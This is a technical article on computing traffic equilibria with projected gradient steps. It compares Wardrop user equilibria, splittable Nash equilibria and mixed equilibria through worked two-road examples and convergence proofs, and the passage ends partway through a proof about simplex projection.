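# Computing user equilibria with projected gradient steps over path choices

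## Routing games, path shares and three meanings of equilibrium

A routing game is a mathematical model of travellers who choose paths through a shared network in which each road gets slower as more traffic uses it. Each traveller's fastest route depends on what the others choose, so researchers look for an equilibrium, a pattern of choices that no traveller has a reason to change. Transport planners compute equilibria to judge where to add road capacity or how high to set a toll, and engineers apply the same models to telecommunication networks, as Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) describe in *Wardrop Equilibria*.

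One way to compute an equilibrium is to write each user's path choices as a list of weights, reduce the weights on costly paths, and then project the list back onto the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. This update is called a projected gradient step. A commuter in a large city, a freight company with half the trucks on the road, and a driver who chooses a path by tossing a coin may all have the same weights, but the update needs a different cost for each, and their equilibria differ too.

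### The network and its costs

A road network consists of junctions and one-way roads between them. Traffic is divided into origin-destination pairs, each with a start, an end and a demand d, the amount of traffic that must travel between them. A path is a sequence of roads from the start to the end. The standard model treats traffic as a fluid, so a flow of 12.5 vehicles is allowed. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) explain in *Transportation Network Analysis* that the reason is mostly computational, since requiring whole vehicles makes the problem extremely hard to solve even on small networks.

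The path-road incidence matrix Δ has a row for each road and a column for each path, with a 1 where the path uses the road and a 0 elsewhere. If h is the vector of path flows, the vector of road flows is x = Δh. A path's cost is the sum of the costs of its roads, so if c is the vector of road costs at these flows, the vector of path costs is C = Δᵀc.

In a four-junction example from Boyles and colleagues, 60 vehicles travel from junction 2 to junction 4 and 40 travel from junction 1 to junction 4. Suppose each group divides evenly over its paths, with 30 vehicles on each of the first group's two paths and 10 on each of the second group's four. If x is the number of vehicles on a road, the cost is 10x on roads 1→2 and 3→4, 50 + x on 1→3 and 2→4, and 10 + x on 2→3 and 3→2.

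| Road | 2-3-4 | 2-4 | 1-2-4 | 1-2-3-4 | 1-3-4 | 1-3-2-4 | Road flow | Road cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 1→3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 70 |
| 2→3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 3→2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2→4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 3→4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| **Path cost** | 550 | 100 | 300 | 750 | 570 | 190 | | |

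The even division is a feasible traffic pattern but far from an equilibrium. Of the sixty vehicles that start at junction 2, half take a path with a cost of 550, while the other half make the same trip at a cost of 100. The two groups also share roads, so the costs of one group depend on the routes the other takes.

In practice the road cost is usually the BPR cost, named after the US Bureau of Public Roads:

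c(x) = t(1 + η(x/k)^ζ)

Here t is the travel time on the empty road, k is its capacity, and η and ζ are parameters that modellers fit to data or, without data, set to 0.15 and 4. With those values, travel takes 15% longer at capacity than on an empty road, and 3.4 times as long at twice capacity. The formula accepts flows above capacity. Modellers usually interpret x as the number of drivers who want to use the road, and count time spent queuing as extra delay.

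### Path shares and the simplex

It is convenient to separate how much traffic a user has from how the user spreads it. The path share p_s is the weight that a user or population puts on path s, and d·p_s is the resulting flow. With m available paths, the possible share vectors form the simplex:

{ p : p_s ≥ 0 for every path s, and p_1 + … + p_m = 1 }

For two paths the simplex is a line segment, for three a triangle. Its corners are the choices that put everything on one path.

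With several users, each has their own simplex, and a complete description of the traffic picks one point from each. The set of all such combinations is the product of the simplices. For two users with two paths each, this product is a square whose coordinates are the shares that each user puts on the first path. The users' shares are linked only through the costs, since each constraint involves a single user's shares. If the travellers are too small to track individually, there is one simplex for each origin-destination pair.

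Researchers interpret the numbers that make up a point in this space in three ways. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, list the corresponding models as nonatomic games (a continuum of negligible travellers), atomic splittable games (finitely many users, each dividing a weight over paths) and atomic unsplittable games (finitely many users, each taking one path). Each model has its own cost field, the vector that a gradient method must use in its update.

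A small network illustrates the difference. Two roads connect the same origin and destination, and total demand is 1. Travel time is c_A(x) = 1 + 2x on road A at flow x and c_B(y) = 2.25 + y on road B at flow y, with x + y = 1. Road A is quicker when empty, but its travel time rises twice as fast with flow.

### Negligible travellers

Suppose first that the shares describe a whole population. A share of 3/4 on road A then means that three quarters of the travellers take it, each too small to affect the travel time. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Masiha, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) represents the population this way, as a single point on the simplex.

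The equilibrium condition goes back to 1952, when Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, proposed two criteria for how traffic might distribute itself. Under his first criterion "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. Modern definitions relax the last part slightly and let an unused path tie with the used ones. In symbols, for any two paths s and r between the same endpoints:

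if p_s > 0, then C_s ≤ C_r

This is Wardrop's condition, and a pattern that satisfies it is a user equilibrium. The cost field is the vector of path costs. A traveller who switches paths doesn't noticeably change any road's cost, so the traveller only needs to compare current path costs.

In the two-road example, suppose both roads carry traffic. Their costs must then be equal:

1 + 2x = 2.25 + (1 − x), so 3x = 2.25 and x = 3/4

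Both roads cost 2.5. The corners are not equilibria because travellers would switch roads in either case. With everyone on A, the costs of A and B are 3 and 2.25, and with everyone on B they are 1 and 3.25. Corners can be equilibria in other networks. If road B cost 4 + y instead, everyone would take A at a cost of 3. Masiha and colleagues have a simpler case in which one road costs its own flow and the other a constant θ. The equilibrium share of the first road is θ when θ is between 0 and 1, 0 when θ is lower, and 1 when θ is higher.

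With BPR travel times, the calculation is the same but needs a numerical solver. Boyles and colleagues send 7,000 vehicles over two routes. One takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400, and the other takes 10 minutes and has a capacity of 2,200. At equilibrium, 3,376 vehicles take the longer route and 3,624 the shorter one, and both routes take 21.0 minutes. The shorter route runs well over capacity, and the congestion removes its entire time advantage.

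For negligible travellers there is also a single function whose minimum is the equilibrium. It is due to the economist Martin Beckmann and his co-authors, whose work on road traffic appeared as Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*. The Beckmann potential adds up, over all roads e, the area under the cost curve from zero to the current flow:

Φ(x) = Σ_e ∫₀^{x_e} c_e(u) du

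Moving a tiny flow ε from path s to path r lowers the integral for each road on s by about ε times that road's cost, and raises the integral for each road on r in the same way. The potential Φ therefore changes by about ε(C_r − C_s), and the vector of path costs is the gradient of Φ with respect to path flows. If s is used and costs more than r, the move lowers Φ, so the starting point was not a minimum. At a minimum, no used path can cost more than an alternative, which is Wardrop's condition. Conversely, if road costs never decrease with flow, Φ is convex and every point that satisfies the condition is a minimum.

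For the two roads:

Φ = x + x² + 2.25(1 − x) + (1 − x)²/2 = 1.5x² − 2.25x + 2.75

The derivative is 3x − 2.25, which is exactly c_A − c_B, and it vanishes at x = 3/4.

The potential and total travel time are different functions with different minima. Total travel time is x(1 + 2x) + y(2.25 + y), and its derivative along the segment is 6x − 3.25, so the minimum lies at x = 13/24, or about 0.54. Average travel time there is about 2.37, against 2.5 at the user equilibrium. Minimising the average is Wardrop's second criterion. He thought it was more efficient than the first, but that the first was more likely in practice, since traffic would tend to settle where no driver gains by changing route.

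If road costs strictly increase with flow, the equilibrium flow on every road is unique, but Correa and Stier-Moses note that the path flows need not be. This can happen on larger networks, such as a trip with two stages, each offering an upper and a lower road. Sending half the traffic upper-upper and half lower-lower puts the same flow on each of the four roads as sending half upper-lower and half lower-upper. A method that works with path shares can therefore end at different shares from different starting points, even though the final road flows are the same.

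### Users who divide a demand

Now let each share vector belong to one user with a sizeable demand, such as a freight company that sends some of its trucks one way and some the other. The user cares about the total cost of all these trucks. If x_{i,e} is user i's own load on road e and X_e the load from everyone together, the user pays

Σ_e x_{i,e} c_e(X_e)

A splittable Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no user can lower this total by dividing their demand differently while the others keep their divisions fixed.

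The gradient now has an extra term. Adding a little load to road e costs the user c_e(X_e) for the new load, and it also slows down the load that the user already has there. By the product rule, the own marginal cost is

c_e(X_e) + x_{i,e} c_e′(X_e)

that is, cost plus own load times slope. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, uses this operator to characterise the equilibria, under the assumption that each road cost is nondecreasing and that x·c_e(x) is convex. The convexity makes each user's own problem convex, so a user with no profitable small change has no profitable large one either. BPR costs satisfy it. For a path, the user adds up own marginal costs along its roads, and at equilibrium every path that the user employs has the lowest such sum. (If the method updates shares rather than loads, the gradient also picks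 up the user's demand as a factor. That changes how fast a user moves but not where the equilibrium is.)

Let two users each divide a demand of 1/2 over the two roads, and write x_1 and x_2 for their loads on road A, with X = x_1 + x_2. User 1 has a load of 1/2 − x_1 on road B. Equal own marginal costs require

1 + 2X + 2x_1 = 2.25 + (1 − X) + (1/2 − x_1)

which simplifies to 3X + 3x_1 = 2.75. User 2 has the same equation with x_2 in place of x_1, so the two loads must be equal and x_1 = X/2. Then 4.5X = 2.75 and X = 11/18, or about 0.61. Each user puts 11/36 of a unit on A and 7/36 on B.

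Road A now has a cost of 20/9, about 2.22, and road B has a cost of 95/36, about 2.64. A negligible traveller on B would switch at once. A user with 11/36 already on A does not, because extra load there would slow down the rest of that user's traffic. With this effect included, the user's own marginal cost is 17/6, about 2.83, on both roads. A program that used plain road costs in the update would miss this equilibrium and move to a share of 3/4 on road A.

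The size of the users determines how far the result lies from the user equilibrium. Repeating the calculation with n equal users gives a load on road A of

(2.25n + 1) / (3(n + 1))

A single user who controls all the traffic puts 13/24 there, which minimizes total travel time. The load is 11/18 with two users and 0.712 with ten, and it approaches 3/4 as n grows. Jacquot and Wan trace the general version of this limit to work by Haurie and Marcotte in the 1980s, and prove their own version for parallel roads, with bounds on the distance between the equilibria.

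The potential does not carry over in general. Harks points out that a convex potential exists when road costs are affine functions shared by all users, as they are here, but that there is generally no potential even with quadratic costs. Different users' own marginal costs are then gradients of different functions, and there may be no single quantity that all the updates reduce.

### Drivers who draw one path at random

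Finally, the shares can be probabilities. A driver with a share of 3/4 on road A chooses A with probability 3/4 and puts their entire weight on the chosen road, so the traffic is random. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, no driver can lower their expected cost by changing their own probabilities.

*Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) gives the cost that such a driver compares. If driver i, with weight w_i, uses road e, the load there is w_i plus the weights of all other drivers who draw a path through e, and the road's expected cost is the expectation of c_e at this load. A path's expected cost is the sum over its roads, and in equilibrium every path that the driver takes with positive probability must have the lowest expected cost. These expected path costs form the cost field. They depend on the other drivers' probabilities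 but not on the driver's own, because the load already includes the driver's full weight, so there is no extra slope term.

For the example, take two drivers who each carry 1/2. Driving alone costs 2 on road A and 2.75 on road B, and sharing the road costs 3 on A and 3.25 on B. If the other driver takes A with probability q, the expected costs are

- on A: 2(1 − q) + 3q = 2 + q
- on B: 2.75q + 3.25(1 − q) = 3.25 − q/2

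A driver randomises only when the routes have equal expected costs, which gives 1.5q = 1.25 and q = 5/6. By symmetry, both drivers take A with probability 5/6, and each has an expected cost of 17/6.

The game also has two pure equilibria, in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver takes A and the other takes B. The driver on A has a cost of 2, which would rise to 3.25 after switching, and the driver on B has a cost of 2.75, which would rise to 3, so neither gains by switching. The other two combinations are not equilibria, because a driver can reduce their cost by 0.25 by switching when both are on A, and by 1.25 when both are on B. Both drivers are better off in either pure equilibrium than in the mixed one, where they are both on A with probability 25/36. The mixed equilibrium is also unstable under gradient steps, so a method that starts near it tends to move away.

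Robert Rosenthal used a potential function in 1973 to prove that pure equilibria exist whenever all drivers have the same weight. Cominetti and colleagues note that with unequal weights and curved costs, only mixed equilibria are guaranteed. They also show that a game can have many equilibria. On two identical parallel roads, for example, some drivers can commit to one road, some to the other, and the rest can randomise in any way that equalises the expected costs.

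These differences disappear as the drivers get smaller. Cominetti and colleagues prove that if the weights shrink to zero and total demand converges, the random loads in any sequence of mixed equilibria approach user equilibria of the limiting game. Their proof uses the fact that the variance of a road's load is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared weights, so with 100 drivers of weight 1/100 the standard deviation is at most 0.05. In the two-road example, the symmetric equilibrium probability for n drivers is (2.25n − 2)/(3(n − 1)), which is 5/6 for two drivers and 0.759 for ten. It falls toward 3/4 as n grows, whereas the corresponding share rises toward 3/4 when users can split their demand.

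Work on navigation apps sometimes mixes these meanings of equilibrium. In *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (Yang, Lei and Zhu, 2024), the app recommends a probability for each path. The paper then treats that probability as the expected volume the user generates and evaluates each road's cost at the expected flow. *PRADA* (2024), a paper on attacks against such apps, likewise defines a user equilibrium recommendation as a profile of mixed strategies and computes it as a fixed point of a projected gradient step.

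The cost at the expected flow differs from the expected cost for two reasons. First, a driver who takes a road adds their full weight to its flow, whereas the expected flow counts only their weight times the probability that they take it. At the mixed equilibrium above, the expected flow on A is 5/6, which gives a cost of 2.67, but a driver who takes A has an expected cost of 2.83. Second, cost can be a nonlinear function of flow. If the flow on a BPR road with the usual parameters is equally likely to be zero or at capacity, the average delay is 7.5% of the empty travel time, while the delay at the average flow is under 1%.

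In Yang and colleagues' equilibrium condition, a user who changes their probabilities also changes the expected flow and hence the road costs. This is mathematically the same as a user dividing a demand, whatever the strategy is called. For two users of weight 1/2 on the two roads, the condition gives 11/18, not 5/6. The distinction hardly matters for thousands of small users, because both models approach the user equilibrium, but with a few heavy users, the equilibrium to be computed depends on the model.

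## Why the fixed points of a projected gradient step are equilibria

The same update works for all three kinds of traveller, as long as it uses the right cost field. Let P be the list of everyone's path shares and F(P) the cost field at those shares. A projected gradient step with step size α replaces P with

proj[P − αF(P)]

where proj sends a vector to the nearest feasible list of shares. A fixed point is a P that the step leaves unchanged.

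In the two-road example with negligible travellers, an even split gives road A a cost of 2 and road B a cost of 2.75. With α = 0.2, subtracting 0.2 times the costs from the shares gives 0.1 and −0.05, which is not a division of traffic. The nearest point on the simplex is (0.575, 0.425), so the step moves some traffic to the lower-cost road. At the user equilibrium (0.75, 0.25), both roads cost 2.5. The subtraction takes 0.5 from each share, and the projection adds 0.5 back to each. The projection cancels the subtraction because the costs are equal on both roads, even though they are far from zero.

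### From the nearest point to a variational inequality

The general proof needs one fact about projections. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, as simplices and their products do. If z is the point of a convex set K nearest to q, then the direction from z to q makes a right or obtuse angle with the direction from z to any other point y of K:

(q − z)·(y − z) ≤ 0 for every y in K

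To see why, move from z a fraction t of the way to y. The squared distance to q becomes

‖q − z‖² − 2t(q − z)·(y − z) + t²‖y − z‖²

If the inner product were positive, the middle term would outweigh the last one for small t, and some point of K would be nearer to q than z is. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every y in K, setting t = 1 shows that every other y in K is further from q than z is. So z is the projection of q onto K exactly when the inequality holds for every y in K.

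Now P is a fixed point exactly when P is the projection of q = P − αF(P). Put z = P in the inequality. Then q − z = −αF(P), and the condition is −αF(P)·(Q − P) ≤ 0 for every feasible Q. Dividing by −α gives

F(P)·(Q − P) ≥ 0 for every feasible Q

This is a variational inequality. The converse also holds, so the solutions of the inequality are exactly the fixed points. Because α cancels, the fixed points are the same for every positive step size, although the step size does affect whether repeated steps converge to a fixed point. Nagurney (2017), in *Variational Inequality Theory*, states the result for any closed convex set. It also holds when the projection uses a suitably rescaled distance, as in *A Variable-Metric Non-monotone Line Search Method for Mixed Variational Inequalities* (2026).

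Boyles and colleagues explain the inequality with a physical analogy. An object sits in a frictionless container, and a force pushes it in the direction −F(P). It stays still if the force is zero or if the wall blocks every direction in which the force would move it. For path shares, the container is the simplex.

Hartman and Stampacchia introduced variational inequalities in 1966 to study partial differential equations. According to Nagurney, Stella Dafermos recognised in 1980 that the traffic equilibrium conditions Smith had written down a year earlier were a variational inequality. Projection algorithms came from optimisation, where Goldstein, and independently Levitin and Polyak, proposed them. Magnanti and Perakis (1993), in *On the Convergence of Classical Variational Inequality Algorithms*, name Dafermos, Bertsekas and Gafni among those who then studied these algorithms for traffic.

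### From the inequality to path costs

For a single population, F(P) is the vector of path costs C. Suppose P solves the variational inequality and path s carries traffic. Let Q be the same as P except that a small share ε moves from s to another path r. Then

C·(Q − P) = ε(C_r − C_s) ≥ 0

so s costs no more than r. This holds for every alternative r, which is Wardrop's condition. For the converse, suppose every used path has the least cost m. The average cost C·P is then m. At the same path costs, any other division Q has an average of at least m, so C·(Q − P) ≥ 0.

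This comparison holds costs at their current values. C·P is the current average travel time, and C·Q is what the average would be if travellers switched roads without changing any road's travel time. When everyone is on road A, A costs 3 and B costs 2.25, so moving a share y to B changes the average at these costs by −0.75y. The inequality fails, so this corner isn't a fixed point. If road B costs 4 + y instead, the same move changes the average by +y, and the corner is a fixed point.

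With several users, the inner product is a sum with one term per user:

F(P)·(Q − P) = Σ_i F_i(P)·(Q_i − P_i)

If every user's term is non-negative for all their alternatives, so is the sum. Conversely, if the sum is non-negative for every Q, we can choose a Q that changes only user i's shares. The other terms vanish, so user i's term must be non-negative. The projection also separates by user, because the squared distance between two profiles is the sum of the users' squared distances. A program can therefore project each user's list onto that user's simplex. Users can have different step sizes without changing the fixed points, so multiplying a user's gradient by their demand does not move the equilibrium.

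The fixed point depends on the cost field. In the earlier example of two users who each divide a demand of 1/2, the fixed point puts 11/18 of the traffic on A when the steps use each user's own marginal costs, and 3/4 when they use plain road costs.

Yang, Lei and Zhu (2023), in *Strategic Information Attacks on Incentive-Compatible Navigational Recommendations in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, state one inequality with own marginal costs and another with plain path costs, and treat their solutions as equivalent. They argue that a user whose paths all cost the same has no reason to change. But a user with a sizeable demand changes the costs by moving, so the two inequalities can have different solutions. For example, suppose that at the user equilibrium of the two roads, each of the two users has 3/8 on A and 1/8 on B, for a total cost of 1.25 each. One user can reduce their total cost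 to about 1.22 by cutting their load on A to 13/48.

The proof does not require a potential. If one exists, the variational inequality is the first-order condition for minimising it. Nagurney gives the condition for a convex potential, which is that the matrix of derivatives of F is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Symmetry usually fails for users who divide a demand. On a road with cost c and loads x_1 and x_2 that total X, user 1's own marginal cost changes with user 2's load at the rate c′(X) + x_1c″(X), while user 2's changes with user 1's load at the rate c′(X) + x_2c″(X). These rates are equal for straight-line costs, but for curved costs they generally differ when the loads are unequal.

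### Existence

The fixed-point form also gives a short proof that an equilibrium exists. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. A product of simplices is closed, bounded and convex, and the projection always returns a point in it. The only condition left to check is that the step is continuous.

Let z and z′ be the projections of q and q′. Adding the obtuse-angle inequality for z, with y = z′, to the one for z′, with y = z, gives

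‖z − z′‖² ≤ (q − q′)·(z − z′) ≤ ‖q − q′‖ ‖z − z′‖

so projecting two points never moves them further apart. The projection is therefore continuous, and if the cost field is continuous, so is the whole step.

With two roads, we can see why Brouwer's theorem holds by plotting the share of traffic on A after a step against the share before it. The curve starts at or above the diagonal, because no share can fall below 0, and ends at or below it, because no share can exceed 1. Since the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the step leaves the share unchanged.

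An equilibrium may not exist if travel times are not continuous in the traffic flows. Suppose road A takes 1 minute when it carries at most half the traffic and 3 minutes when it carries more, while road B always takes 2 minutes. If A carries at most half the traffic, travellers on B would save a minute by switching to A. If it carries more, travellers on A would save a minute by switching to B, so no split of the traffic is an equilibrium.

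Boyles and colleagues also describe a more direct approach, which maps each traffic pattern to the patterns that use only its cheapest paths. When paths tie, there are many such patterns, so this approach needs Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps whose values are sets. The projected step always has a single result, so Brouwer's theorem is enough. Neither theorem provides a way to find the equilibrium, and repeated steps from a given start may not reach it.

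### When a fixed point is a Nash equilibrium

Yang and colleagues study navigation apps that recommend path probabilities to each user. A recommendation is incentive compatible for a user if no other path probabilities would lower that user's expected cost while everyone else's recommendations stay the same. Their Proposition 1 states that a profile of recommendations is incentive compatible for every user exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. This is close to a restatement, since both definitions contain the same inequality. They then argue that a user's best responses are the fixed points of that user's projected gradient update, so a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every user's update leaves it unchanged. Their model also includes drivers who don't use the app, but their flow is a constant in the update and does not affect the argument.

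The last equivalence needs an assumption about each user's own cost. Write J_i for user i's total cost, whose gradient with respect to the user's own shares is F_i. If no change of shares can lower J_i, then J_i cannot start to fall in any feasible direction, so F_i·(Q_i − P_i) ≥ 0. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a fixed point as long as J_i is differentiable. In the other direction, the inequality only rules out improvement through small changes. If J_i is convex in the user's own shares, it lies above its tangent, and

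J_i(Q_i) ≥ J_i(P_i) + F_i·(Q_i − P_i) ≥ J_i(P_i)

which rules out improvement through large changes too.

Without convexity, a fixed point can be the worst choice available. Suppose a company ships one unit over two identical routes with volume discounts, so that each route costs 2 − x per unit at load x. If x is the load on the first route, the company's total cost is 1 + 2x − 2x². This is highest, at 1.5, when the load is split evenly, and lowest, at 1, when everything goes by one route. At the even split, the company's own marginal cost is 1 on both routes, so a projected gradient step leaves the split unchanged.

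This issue arises only for users who divide a demand among paths. For negligible travellers, Wardrop's condition defines equilibrium in terms of current path costs. A driver who draws one path at random has an expected cost that is linear, and therefore convex, in their own path probabilities.

Yang and colleagues evaluate road costs at expected flows, so their users are mathematically in the group that needs convexity. To check it, they compute the Hessian H of a user's cost, the matrix of its second derivatives. The cost is convex if H is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every vector v. They use a sufficient condition called diagonal dominance, which requires each diagonal entry to be at least as large as the sum of the other entries in its row. For BPR costs with exponent ζ = 1, the entry for paths r and s adds up a positive number for every road the two paths share. If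 each road is on at most two of a user's paths, each road on path r contributes to at most one off-diagonal entry in that row, and the condition holds.

The restriction is easy to violate. In the paper's larger test network, based on Sioux Falls, users travelling from junction 1 to junction 10 have three paths, all ending with the road from 9 to 10. The paper uses ζ = 4 there and warns that the cost is "not necessarily convex".

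In fact it is convex, and the restriction on shared roads is unnecessary. Let Δ_i be the part of the path-road incidence matrix with user i's paths as columns, and let the user's demand be 1. On a road e with total load X_e, differentiating the user's own marginal cost with respect to the user's load x_{i,e} gives

w_e = 2c_e′(X_e) + x_{i,e}c_e″(X_e)

Path shares affect the cost only through road loads, so the Hessian is H = Δ_iᵀWΔ_i, where W is the diagonal matrix of the numbers w_e. For any vector v,

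vᵀHv = Σ_e w_e (Δ_iv)_e²

This is a sum of squares with weights w_e, so H is positive semidefinite whenever no w_e is negative, no matter how many paths share a road. For example, if three paths share a single congestible road, every entry of H is the same number w. Diagonal dominance fails because w is less than 2w, but vᵀHv = w(v_1 + v_2 + v_3)², which is never negative.

For a BPR road with empty travel time t and capacity k, the weight is

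w = (tηζ/k)(X/k)^(ζ−1) [2 + (ζ − 1)x/X]

where x is the user's own load. Since x/X lies between 0 and 1, the bracket is at least 2 when ζ ≥ 1 and at least 1 + ζ when ζ is between 0 and 1. The weight is therefore non-negative for every exponent above 0. (For exponents below 1 the formula breaks down on an empty road, where the slope is infinite, but convexity extends to that case by continuity.) The fixed points on the Sioux Falls network are therefore true Nash equilibria of the model at expected flows.

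Harks gives a more general argument that w is non-negative. Suppose a road's cost never decreases and x·c(x) is convex, so that 2c′(X) + Xc″(X) ≥ 0. If c″(X) is non-negative, so is w. If c″(X) is negative, replacing X with the user's own smaller load x brings the negative term closer to zero, so w is still non-negative. Road costs may also differ between users. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) assumes that each user's road costs are increasing and convex, and concludes that the first-order condition is necessary and sufficient for a best response.

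A convex cost can still have flat directions. On the two-stage trip from the previous section, a user can change path shares without changing any road load. Then Δ_iv = 0, the cost stays the same, and every point on a segment of path shares can be a fixed point.

### Multiplicative updates have extra resting points

A common alternative to projection is to multiply each share by a factor that is smaller for costlier paths, and then rescale the shares to sum to 1:

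new p_s = p_s exp(−αC_s) / Σ_r p_r exp(−αC_r)

The shares stay non-negative without a projection. But a path with a share of zero stays at zero, however low its cost. The update leaves the shares unchanged whenever all the used paths have equal costs, whatever the costs of the unused paths. In particular, every corner of the simplex is a fixed point.

When everyone is on road A, the multiplicative update keeps everyone there even though B is faster, while a projected step with α = 0.2 moves a share of 0.075 to B. Yang and colleagues (2023) define Nash stationarity as the property that a process rests at equilibria and nowhere else. Projected gradient steps have this property under the conditions above, but multiplicative updates don't.

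The usual remedy is to start with a positive share on every path. The shares then never reach zero in exact arithmetic, but a tiny share can take many steps to recover. If B starts with one millionth of the traffic and α is 0.2, the multiplicative update takes more than 75 steps to raise B's share to 0.075.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A program rarely reaches a fixed point exactly, so it needs a measure of how close it is. One candidate is the distance that a step moves the shares:

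r_α(P) = ‖P − proj[P − αF(P)]‖

The change that a step makes to the shares is zero exactly at a fixed point. Elsewhere its size depends on α, even though the location of the fixed points doesn't. When traffic is split evenly between the two roads, a step with α = 0.001 changes the share on A by 0.000375. A program that stopped when the shares changed by less than 0.001 would stop there, although a quarter of the traffic would still have to switch roads to reach equilibrium. The same problem arises when a program reduces its step size over time, because the changes then shrink even if the shares are far from equilibrium.

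Dividing by α removes much of this dependence. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, use r_α/α as a standard error measure, under the names gradient mapping norm and natural residual. Some dependence remains, because a long step can run into the edge of the simplex. According to *Golden Ratio Algorithms for Variational Inequalities* (2018), r_α never decreases as α grows, while r_α/α never increases. If β is larger than α, this gives

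r_α ≤ r_β ≤ (β/α) r_α

so a program can compare measurements at different step sizes, but only within these limits.

Transport planners more often use measures that don't involve α. To calculate the relative gap, Boyles and colleagues divide total travel time by what it would be if everyone took the currently fastest path and travel times stayed the same, then subtract 1. They consider a value between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ small enough for most practical purposes. The average excess cost is the difference between the same two totals, divided by the number of travellers. The maximum excess cost is the largest amount by which the travel time on any used path exceeds that on the fastest one. These measures test Wardrop's condition directly, whereas flows may stop changing only because an algorithm is stuck.

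The measures can rank two traffic patterns differently. In the table, the first pattern has 90% of traffic on A with the usual costs, and the second has 99% on A with B's cost changed to 4 + y.

| Measure | 90% on A, usual costs | 99% on A, B costs 4 + y |
|---|---|---|
| Change in A's share, α = 0.01 | 0.00225 | 0.00515 |
| The same change divided by α | 0.225 | 0.515 |
| Change in A's share, α = 1 | 0.225 | 0.01 |
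| The same change divided by α | 0.225 | 0.01 |
| Relative gap | 0.172 | 0.0035 |
| Average excess cost | 0.405 | 0.0103 |
| Maximum excess cost | 0.45 | 1.03 |

In the second pattern, only 1% of the traffic is on the wrong road, but that road is much slower. A short step mainly measures the difference in travel time, as the maximum excess cost does, so it ranks this pattern as worse than the first. A long step moves all of the misplaced 1% and stops at the corner, so it ranks this pattern as better, as the relative gap does.

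There is also a direct mathematical link. Kim and Alacaoglu define the gap of a point as the largest value of F(P)·(P − Q) over all feasible Q. With path costs as the field, the best Q puts everyone on the fastest paths, so for a single population with shares that sum to 1, the gap is exactly the average excess cost. The obtuse-angle inequality and their proof together give

r_α²/α ≤ gap ≤ (D + α‖F(P)‖) r_α/α

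where D is the largest distance between two feasible points, √2 for a single simplex. A small gap therefore guarantees a small step, and a small value of r_α/α guarantees a small gap.

For users who divide a demand among paths, the gap has to use each user's own marginal costs. At the splittable equilibrium, with 11/18 of the traffic on A, the ordinary relative gap is 7.3% even though neither user can gain by moving, while the gap with own marginal costs is zero. Away from this equilibrium, convexity makes each user's part of the marginal-cost gap an upper limit on what that user could save by changing their division alone. At the user equilibrium, with 3/4 of the traffic on A, that limit is 0.234 for each of the two users, but the most either could save is 0.033.

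## Computing the projection and choosing the paths

With two roads, the projection either adds the same number to both shares or returns a corner of the simplex. With many paths, several shares can be negative after the subtraction, so a program needs a general rule for finding the nearest point of the simplex. Equilibria are no longer fixed points if the program instead sets negative shares to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. At the user equilibrium of the two-road example, the subtraction with α = 0.2 gives (0.25, −0.25). Rescaling then gives (1, 0), which puts everyone on road A, while the projection returns the equilibrium, (0.75, 0.25).

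### Sort, subtract and clip

The exact projection subtracts a single number τ, the threshold, from every coordinate and replaces negative results with zero. Only one value of τ makes the results sum to 1. To find it for a vector q with n coordinates, Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give this procedure:

1. Sort the coordinates from largest to smallest, u_1 ≥ u_2 ≥ … ≥ u_n.
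2. For each j, compute τ_j = (u_1 + … + u_j − 1)/j. Subtracting τ_j from the j largest coordinates would make them sum to 1.
3. Let ρ be the last j for which u_j is greater than τ_j, and set τ = τ_ρ.
4. Return z_s = max(q_s − τ, 0) for each s, in the original order.

For the vector (0.7, 0.5, −0.1), the calculation is

| j | u_j | Sum of the j largest | τ_j | u_j − τ_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
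| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.033 | −0.133 |

The last positive entry in the final column is at j = 2, so τ = 0.1 and the projection is (0.6, 0.4, 0).

The formula in step 4 follows from the optimality conditions. The projection minimises ½‖z − q‖² over the simplex, and the gradient is z − q. By the argument that led from the Beckmann potential to Wardrop's condition, z_s − q_s must equal the lowest entry of the gradient, denoted −τ, wherever z_s is positive. So z_s = q_s − τ when z_s is positive, and q_s ≤ τ when z_s is zero, which gives z_s = max(q_s − τ, 0). In effect, the projection solves a small routing game with one road per coordinate and a cost of z_s − q_s on each.

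It remains to check that step 3 counts the positive coordinates correctly. Let ρ now be the number of positive coordinates in the true projection, and τ the true threshold. Substituting 1 = u_1 + … + u_ρ − ρτ into the definition of τ_j gives

- for j ≤ ρ: j(u_j − τ_j) = j(u_j − τ) + Σ_{i=j+1}^{ρ} (u_i − τ) > 0
- for j > ρ: j(u_j − τ_j) = ρ(u_j − τ) + Σ_{i=ρ+1}^{j} (u_j − u_i) ≤ 0

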